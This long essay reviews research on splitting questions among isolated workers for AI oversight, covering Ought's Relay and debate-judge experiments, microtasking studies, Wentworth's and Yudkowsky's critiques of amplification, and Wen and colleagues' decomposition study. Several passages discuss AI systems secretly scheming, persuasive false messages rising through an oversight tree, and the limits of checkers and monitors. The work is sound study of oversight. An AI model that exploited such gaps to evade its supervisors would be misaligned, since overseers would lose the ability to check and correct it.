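Ought's other experiment, Relay, ran from September to November 2018. Volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that require both mathematics and programming. The first player received a puzzle, made notes in a shared document and wrote code in a shared editor. After ten minutes, a new player took over. The chain ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

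Unlike workers in isolation, Relay players could see the original problem and everything their predecessors had written. But on a hard problem, reading it all could take their full ten minutes, so to make progress they had to rely on smaller tasks that earlier players had prepared.

Ought initially counted 98 participants and about 47 hours of work, and later gave the figures as 103 and 48. The players started 40 problems and solved four. These chains show how differently the attempts went:

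| Problem | Turns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | Solved, with each player quickly building on the previous work |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | Unsolved, but with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | Unsolved, with an answer that was off by only a hundred-millionth |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | Unsolved, with a mistake in one line of code |

Many chains stopped before even a single programmer could have been expected to finish, so four out of 40 is a better result than it sounds. The 40 problems got 281 turns in all, about seven each, and 15 of them got fewer than five. The organisers estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone.

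### One wrong line and 41 players

The longest chain took almost seven hours of work. Its players had to count the numbers below a certain size that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program tracked which digits had appeared so far in each number, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The mistake was still there when the last player finished, and it probably contributed to the chain's failure.

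Unlike most supervisors, the players could check whether an answer was right, using Project Euler. But a wrong answer didn't show which line to change, and ten minutes was very little time to find one bad line in a complex program written by strangers.

A small test would probably have exposed the mistake. The only ten-digit number that meets the conditions is 9876543210, so the program should count one. With the first digit marked as unused, it would treat the 9 as missing and count none. A player could have run this test without understanding the rest of the program, if an earlier player had asked for it.

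One Relay player remembered making the most progress when there was a clear next step. In a problem about prime numbers, the player read in the notes that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and could write this in ten minutes without understanding the full problem. On other problems, the same player opened a ten-page document listing everything people had tried but not what to do next.

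The primality test was a good subquestion because it is a standard task with a clear input and output. The person writing the function needed to know only that it would receive a number and had to return yes or no. But whoever realized the test was needed must have understood much more of the problem.

### What to leave for the next player

Ought found three habits that seemed helpful:

- Spend part of the turn preparing for the next player, for instance by restating the problem in simpler terms and tidying the notes.
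- Write tests that check whether the solution to a subproblem is correct.
- Keep a list of tasks, marking those that are ready to do next and those that someone still has to make more concrete.

Some players also started to label their notes with square brackets or cross them out, so that others could decide what to skip. On one problem about prime numbers, the notes became so messy that later players spent some of their turns cleaning them up and writing clear next steps. This was a form of repair, since the task had become too hard to continue in ten minutes and the players turned it back into manageable pieces, but it used turns that could have gone into solving the problem.

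As a result of the experiment, Ben Goldhaber, who led it, also recommends deciding first what each part has to return to whoever asked for it. This makes the part easier to work on and the results easier to combine. In the drug-trial example, the reader of each paragraph might have to return what the control group received and whether this was only planned.

These habits require players to give up some of their own progress to help the next person, which usually took several attempts to learn. Most players had little practice, because the pool was large and few returned often. They also varied so much in skill that some couldn't have solved the puzzles alone with unlimited time. Ought therefore couldn't tell how many failures were due to splitting the work, and began running Relay with smaller, more stable teams.

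Even the successes are hard to interpret. According to a second-hand account, one participant found the shared notes mostly useless and said that problems were solved when someone ignored them and worked out the whole answer alone. That doesn't fit Prize Strings, where the players built on each other's work, but it may be true of some of the other three solutions. Ought didn't think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies were most promising.

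### Trees that never finished

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers by splitting questions, partly because any interesting task seemed to require an extremely large tree of subquestions. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the new experiments, in which a participant acting as judge chose between two existing answers to a question, such as what a critic thought of a music album. The judge could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, but one of them was trying to make the wrong answer win. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each one, a new judge decided which expert's reply to trust.

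These trees also became too large. One had 42 subquestions and still had no final answer after 22 people had completed 195 assignments over more than two months. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single path through the tree and concede the rest. If every judge asks six questions, a tree with three levels has 258 subquestions, but a single path has only three. Following one path makes a tree much more likely to finish, although a mistake on another path may go unnoticed.

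Ought had hoped that people would find good ways of splitting questions as they tried to win the game. Participants invented some interesting tactics, but many depended on the rules of the game or on the music reviews. Ought decided that a few people had to work on strategies more intensively, and that a background in probability and logic helped. Its staff would design the strategies and test them one layer at a time. Ought published the results of the film-review experiment in 2020.

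### Would it help to let people talk?

If isolated workers lose important evidence, letting them talk to each other may not fully solve the problem. Psychologists have studied this with *hidden profiles*, tasks in which group members hold different pieces of information and can find the right answer only by combining them. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, in which such groups spent much more time on facts that several members knew than on facts only one member knew. They were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

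Suppose six people discuss the drug trial. Five have read different paragraphs about the planned syrup, and only the sixth has read that the supplier couldn't deliver it. The group will easily find things to say about the syrup, and the sixth person may not realise that nobody else knows about the supplier.

Teams of language models have similar trouble. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) mentions HiddenBench, a test on which groups of models with divided information did much worse than a single model with all of it. In another test, Silo-Bench, models sometimes exchanged enough information but still failed to combine it into a correct answer. So even when workers can talk, someone still has to ask for the right evidence and combine it properly.

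### A comparison with people who worked alone

Unlike Mosaic and Relay, *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, by Aghayi and LaToza, compared teams with similar people who worked alone on the same tasks under controlled conditions. Aghayi and LaToza randomly assigned 28 programmers to work alone or in one of two teams of seven, and gave them all about three and a half hours to write parts of the software for an online shop.

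Team members worked on small tasks, each limited to 15 minutes. They saw a description of one function, its code and its tests, but not the rest of the program. They had to find something the function should do but didn't yet, write a test for it and add the missing code. In other tasks, they reviewed each other's work and rejected about 40% of it.

| | Working alone | Working in a team |
|---|---|---|
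| Time until the first completed task | 164 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Working features per session, out of 39 | 5.3 | 29.5 |
| Working features per person per hour | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Code quality, out of 5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The teams got started sooner, partly because their tasks were much smaller, and they finished far more of the program in the same time. Each person was about 25% less productive, a small loss compared with the slowdown in Mosaic. The difference in code quality was not statistically significant.

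Part of the lost productivity may have come from people undoing each other's work. Only 54% of the code that team members submitted remained at the end. Individual contributions added 2.3 working features per hour, nearly twice as many as were left in the finished program, presumably because later changes broke or replaced some features.

The comparison is imperfect because there were only two teams, their members could ask each other questions, and the programmers who worked alone had to use a remote connection that may have slowed them down. More importantly, the researchers had already divided the program into functions and described what each should do. The teams only had to find and complete small pieces within those functions, whereas Ought's participants had to work out how to divide the whole task themselves.

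Aghayi and LaToza didn't measure how long this preparation took. In a separate industrial project, a designer and an engineer spent two weeks analysing the requirements and preparing the design, and a crowd of six then built a web app over four weeks. If everyone worked full-time, that is four person-weeks of preparation for 24 person-weeks of building, and preparation's share is higher if the crowd worked part-time. Some of the preparation went into deciding what the app should do, which a programmer working alone would also have needed to know, so it is unclear how much extra work the split itself required.

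## Whether repair needs the understanding that the split was meant to replace

In Aghayi and LaToza's experiment, seven people could each work on small pieces of a program because the researchers had understood the whole program well enough to divide it. Someone who repairs a bad split may need the same understanding. That would be a serious problem for factored reasoning, whose purpose is to help supervisors with tasks they can't grasp as a whole. The objection goes like this:

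1. To see that a subquestion misrepresents the parent question, a supervisor has to know what the parent question requires.
2. For a hard question, knowing what it requires is most of the work of answering it.
3. So a supervisor who can repair the split hardly needed it, and one who needs the split can't repair it.

Step 2 is plausible because people often find good questions by first answering worse ones. Someone who asks when the Korean immigrants left each port learns that both dates fall in 1905, and only then sees that the order of the journey matters.

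In a simple model of this process, each answered question increases a person's progress by a fixed share *c*, because better understanding leads to a better next question. After *t* questions, progress has grown by a factor of (1 + *c*)^*t*. If *c* is 10%, answering 50 questions multiplies progress by about 117, while answering seven only about doubles it. A supervisor who writes a few subquestions and waits for the answers is closer to the second case. Delegating the search for good subquestions doesn't obviously help, since whoever takes it on also needs many rounds of asking and answering. The model is crude, because real progress comes in jumps and a worker's full answer may contribute far more than one person can work out in a minute.

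### Wentworth's case against splitting

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes a broader case against splitting problems. He compares iterated amplification to an endless bureaucracy, in which a person with very little time hands parts of a problem to underlings, who have equally little time and underlings of their own. He argues that real bureaucracies do this badly, even though most people in them are decent and trying to help.

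He explains this by the scarcity of good interfaces. An interface is the point where one person's part of the work ends and another's begins, together with whatever has to pass between them. People can use a split that somebody has already found, as on an assembly line, but they struggle to find new ones.

One of Wentworth's examples is a contract that a business owner and a lawyer write together. The owner knows what the contract should achieve but not the law, and the lawyer doesn't know the business. Wentworth expects an owner who is also a legal expert to write a much better contract. He points out that this kind of problem is centuries old, and that anyone who solved it would make a lot of money.

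Wentworth accepts that people can split some problems well. But aligning AI mainly by splitting would require them to split every part of the problem, then every part of those parts, and he thinks one subproblem they can't split could ruin the result. If a project had 500 essential subproblems and people had an independent 99% chance of splitting each one, they would have less than a 1% chance of splitting them all.

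That conclusion is too pessimistic if people notice which subproblem is hard to split, because one person or a close team could try to solve it whole. The danger is a subproblem that is too large to solve that way, or one that people split badly without noticing.

Wentworth doubts that they would notice. Someone who can't tell a real expert from an impressive fraud probably can't tell who would be a good judge of experts either, so choosing an adviser raises the same problem. He also argues that an observer can't tell from watching a system work whether it is asking the right questions, unless the observer already knows what those are. This is close to the objection about repair, and I know of no reply that answers it for every kind of task.

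Wentworth wrote the original case to convey his intuitions rather than his considered opinion. When a commenter objected that such a piece takes a one-sided and probably somewhat mistaken position, he accepted the criticism but thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

### Do the failures of organisations carry over?

Wei Dai, who is also sceptical of amplification, thought Wentworth relied too much on the comparison with human organisations. Members of an organisation have different interests, even when most of them mean well. They are also expensive, so organisations have to economise on them. Copies of one model could share a goal, and a system could cheaply add more copies to coordinate the work.

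Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He also doubted that extra coordinators would help much, because if they did, organisations would spend a far larger part of their budgets on them.

Dai answered that nearly all of economists' explanations for why firms are inefficient depend on conflicting interests, so most of the inefficiency in their models would disappear without that assumption. Wentworth thought those models miss something, because prices also carry information that people with a common goal would need.

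Another participant in the discussion gave the example of a shared house whose residents spent hours each week during the COVID-19 pandemic negotiating what everyone could do. They then agreed to estimate the risk of infection that each of them brought home, and to pay the house a fixed price for it. This greatly reduced the negotiating, although the residents had trusted one another to be honest all along. Dai didn't dispute that finding out how much something burdens another person takes work, but doubted that the work matters much when labour is almost free.

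Wentworth seems to have the stronger argument about bad splits, because even free labour helps only if somebody knows what to ask the extra workers. The worker who read only paragraph 12 had no selfish motive for reporting a placebo, and 40 more workers with the same paragraph would have reported one too.

Wentworth also described how a large tree of well-meaning workers could fail. A worker far down the tree ignores the subquestion and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the next worker passes it on, whether or not it is true. In a huge tree, the messages that reach the top may be the most persuasive ones. A supervisor can block such messages by accepting only "yes", "no" or "the paragraph doesn't say", but a persuasive wrong "yes" would still get through.

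Wentworth did accept one important difference between a company and a system that uses the same model for all its workers. The company has to teach its procedures to every employee, while the system can develop a procedure once and use it everywhere. He thought that proposals relying on this advantage should make it central, and that researchers should test such procedures on people.

### A team in which nobody sees the whole

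Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a different worry about amplification. MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* contains his objections and Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky pictures people who each live for one day and pass messages to one another without any concept of the overall task. He calls this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about someone who knows no Chinese but produces sensible replies by following written rules for handling Chinese characters. Yudkowsky adds that this person couldn't use the room to order the food they like.

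In the same way, Yudkowsky argues, workers' good intentions can guide only what the workers understand. He imagines a team whose members know arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of their day, but who together have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires a real grasp of calculus. He doesn't see how they could do it without blindly carrying out a larger program. They then couldn't tell whether that program was using the method for good or ill, let alone correct it.

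Christiano agreed that these are real difficulties and did not assume that good parts always make a good whole. He hoped to combine workers in ways that make the team more capable without adding a harmful search, such as a search for whatever output the workers will approve. He also accepted that amplification can't do better than a person thinking for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

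Christiano saw this as a disagreement about how far people can split up thinking. He wanted to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and run the experiment. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues still described two questions as open: which tasks people can usefully split, and how to preserve the original objective when they do.

### How a supervisor could manage with less

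Checking something is often easier than producing it. A person who can't find the way through a maze can still check a route that somebody else has drawn. Similarly, finding out what happened in the trial takes much more work than noticing that a subquestion is about plans while the parent question is about events.

How capable a checker must be seems to depend on the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured how well a second model's disagreement reveals a first model's wrong answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, a checker of the same size from a different model family did as well as a much stronger one. Stronger checkers did better on TriviaQA, where models have to supply the facts themselves. There was no clear trend on maths problems. These checkers judged answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about judging splits.

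Assistance doesn't automatically make people better checkers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which it gave human judges no overall advantage on questions where they were unlikely to have relevant knowledge that the model lacked.

Some subquestions also remain hard to check after a task is split, because answering them still takes judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of asking how relevant one experiment is to whether the next AI system is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Experts may disagree about the answer, and a misjudgement could invalidate every conclusion that relies on the experiment.

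A second reply to the objection is that a supervisor can learn about a type of task once and use that knowledge many times. If a developer spends 40 hours learning how papers report control groups, and the repaired system then reads 5,000 papers, the developer has spent about half a minute per paper. If reading a paper properly takes half an hour, reading them all would have taken the developer 2,500 hours.

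The supervisor can also delegate the judging. One worker could list the facts that would settle the parent question, another could list what the subquestions would establish, and a third could compare the two lists. None of them has to answer the parent question. Christiano's plan relies on a related idea. He wants a smarter system to oversee each model and hopes to get that overseer through amplification.

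But the judging team also needs a good split, and Wentworth asks where this stops. Suppose 100 splits are bad, ten of them because of faults that no checker recognises, and each round of checking catches 80% of the remaining recognisable faults. Then 28 bad splits remain after one round, about 14 after two and about 11 after three, and further rounds can't bring the number below ten.

A defender of amplification suggested sending the whole question to many teams, which would try different approaches and criticise one another's work. This protects against a single bad split at the top but gives up isolation at that level. Wentworth answered that even the question's full wording may not capture what the asker wants. In his experience, software engineers often build the wrong thing even after hearing the entire problem explained.

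Finally, a test can reveal a fault that nobody predicted. In Ought's 41-player chain, a tiny test would probably have exposed the wrong line to someone who didn't understand the rest of the program. Wentworth himself would be "a lot more optimistic" about a society of simulated researchers if it could run experiments. This reply is weakest where a failed test would be a disaster. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that developers who are wrong about a system's safety may deploy it before they discover the mistake.

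### The case, the type of task and the local fault

The objection treats "knowing what the parent question requires" as a single kind of knowledge, but a repair can depend on at least three:

| What the repairer understands | In the drug-trial example | Does the objection hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The local fault | "Was it given to them?" doesn't say what "it" means | No |
| The type of task | A trial can plan a placebo and never use it | Only if the knowledge serves very few cases |
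| The single case | This supplier never delivered the syrup | Yes, unless a worker or a test reports the fact |

Repairing a local fault takes very little of the understanding that the split was meant to replace, because the fault is visible in the subquestion or step that failed. A worker who knows nothing about medicine can report an unclear pronoun, and GraSP's agent could open the microwave without reconsidering the rest of its plan.

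A supervisor who understands the type of task can see that "Does this paragraph mention a placebo?" is the wrong question to ask of any paper. Ought's developers used such knowledge to write the keyword rule, which classified nearly all the trials correctly. Their method of selecting text also worked on papers from another field. They had to read some papers closely to gain that knowledge, but not every paper the system would later process.

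This knowledge can even make up for not knowing the case. Ought's rule that a single "no" overrides every "yes" would do this for the syrup trial.

The objection is right about faults that only someone who knows the case can see. For example, when the evidence is spread over a whole film review, a supervisor may have to read the review to learn that a short quotation is misleading, because no general rule about reviews can identify the ten remarks that matter in this one.

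Step 1 of the objection is therefore true if it means that a supervisor has to know what kind of fact would settle the question. Step 2 is most convincing if it means knowing the facts themselves. For questions that resemble many earlier ones, these two kinds of knowledge are quite different, so the argument fails. They are much more similar when a question is the first of its kind, because there are no earlier cases from which to learn what matters. Many of the questions for which alignment researchers want factored reasoning are probably the first of their kind.

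### Programmers repairing what GPT-4 got wrong

The most direct test comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*. They asked whether a good split helps people repair solutions they would otherwise struggle to understand. GPT-4 wrote programs for competition problems. A second step divided each program into functions, each with a description of its subtask, and people then tried to correct the program.

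The researchers judged a split by how quickly and how far people could repair the program. They called this its *assistive value*:

η = ∫₀ᵀ eval(*A*ₜ) d*t*

Here *A*ₜ is the program after *t* minutes of repair, eval is the share of tests it passes, and *T* is the length of the session. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests until someone fixes it, and all of them afterwards. In a 40-minute session, a split that leads to the fix after 10 minutes has a value of 10 × 0.4 + 30 × 1 = 34. One that leads to it after 30 minutes has a value of 22.

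To learn what makes a split useful, the researchers had people repair versions of the same programs that were split differently and explain how the split had helped or hindered them. The researchers chose five pairs of better and worse splits as examples for GPT-4, which then criticised new splits, rewrote them and picked the version it predicted would help most.

They recruited 30 Python programmers, who worked for 177 hours in total. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from national or international programming olympiads. The other 19 could solve problems of medium difficulty but hardly any difficult ones. The test used 30 problems on which GPT-4's program had failed. The researchers checked that a divided program gave the same outputs as the original, so that the splitting step couldn't fix the mistakes.

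| Programs fully repaired, out of 30 | Original program | Program with the learned split |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 9 | 19 |
| Experts | 17 | 27 |

With the split, non-experts did about as well as experts without it. They also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to get programs to pass 68% of their tests on average. The split helped mostly on hard problems and very little on easy ones. Making the pieces smaller wasn't enough, because a mechanical method that turned every loop and condition into its own function produced the most and simplest pieces but didn't help people much.

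These results count against step 2 of the objection. GPT-4 hadn't solved any of the 30 problems, yet it could split its failed programs in ways that helped people solve those problems. Non-experts repaired 19 programs with the split but only nine without it, so they did need it.

Two examples show how a split can reveal what is wrong with a solution. In one, the program had separate functions for two special cases, and people quickly realised that a third was missing. In the other, the function names made it obvious that the program handled a set of doors one at a time, although the doors in the problem affected one another. People could see this fault in how the solution divides the problem before reading the detailed code.

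People could not reliably tell in advance which split would help. When Wen and colleagues showed programmers two splits and asked which would be easier to repair, the majority choice was right 49.5% of the time, about chance. GPT-4 was right 66.7% of the time without examples and 78.1% with them. A supervisor should therefore probably judge splits by how well people work with them rather than by how sensible they look.

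The experiment was also easier than factored reasoning in some respects. The participants saw the whole problem, so they weren't isolated, and they could run tests whenever they liked. Even the non-experts were fairly skilled. Wen and colleagues note that they didn't test programs full of subtle errors that people tend to overlook. The reported times may be unreliable, since the instructions told participants to stop after 30 minutes but the paper reports repairs that took more than an hour.

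GPT-4 benefited less than people when it repaired its own programs. The reported percentages correspond to a rise from 22 to 26 solved problems out of 120 on one set and from 6 to 12 out of 96 on another.

I found no later study that repeats this experiment with today's models. The closest is *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), which in effect tests Wentworth's contract example. A user knows what website they want but not how to specify it, so a model that can write specifications has to find out what they want. The model divides the specification into a tree of small decisions and asks the user about them one by one, mostly by offering options to choose from or rank. The user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". After each part, the model revises the rest of the tree based on the answers, so the user helps repair the split without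 having to inspect it.

On 37 websites, specifications that GPT-5 wrote using this method met 67% of the user's requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. The figures were 62% and 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 55% and 36% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model played the user and had the full list of requirements, so its answers may have been more consistent than a real person's. The results suggest that better questions can close part of the gap between owner and lawyer, though even the best specifications missed about a third of what the user wanted.

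### An omission that no step asks about

The programmers who noticed the missing special case had two similar cases and tests that kept failing, but a supervisor may have neither. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. A supervisor gives each paper to a different worker and asks how strongly it supports the conclusion. Every worker answers correctly, but the supervisor never asks whether the theory is true.

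Suppose the supervisor starts with even odds that the system is safe, and each of the ten papers favours safety by 3 to 1. If the papers were independent, the combined odds of safety would be about 59,000 to 1. But if there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, and the papers provide no evidence either way in that case, the chance that the system is scheming is still about 10%.

None of the usual signals would reveal this omission. The subquestions are clear, and a worker who gets the whole paper instead of an extract will give the same answer. Recombining the subquestions produces something very close to the parent question, which doesn't mention the theory either. The supervisor could have an AI select the few most important papers. That might make a shared assumption easier to spot, but the supervisor would then have to trust the AI's selection.

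The supervisor can ask two people to list, independently, everything the answer depends on, and use the overlap to estimate how many considerations both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many were caught both times. If one person lists 12 considerations, the other lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they have found 14, so about one is probably missing. The estimate assumes that every consideration is equally easy to think of. If both people take the theory for granted, neither will list it, and if their lists are identical, the estimate will be that nothing is missing.
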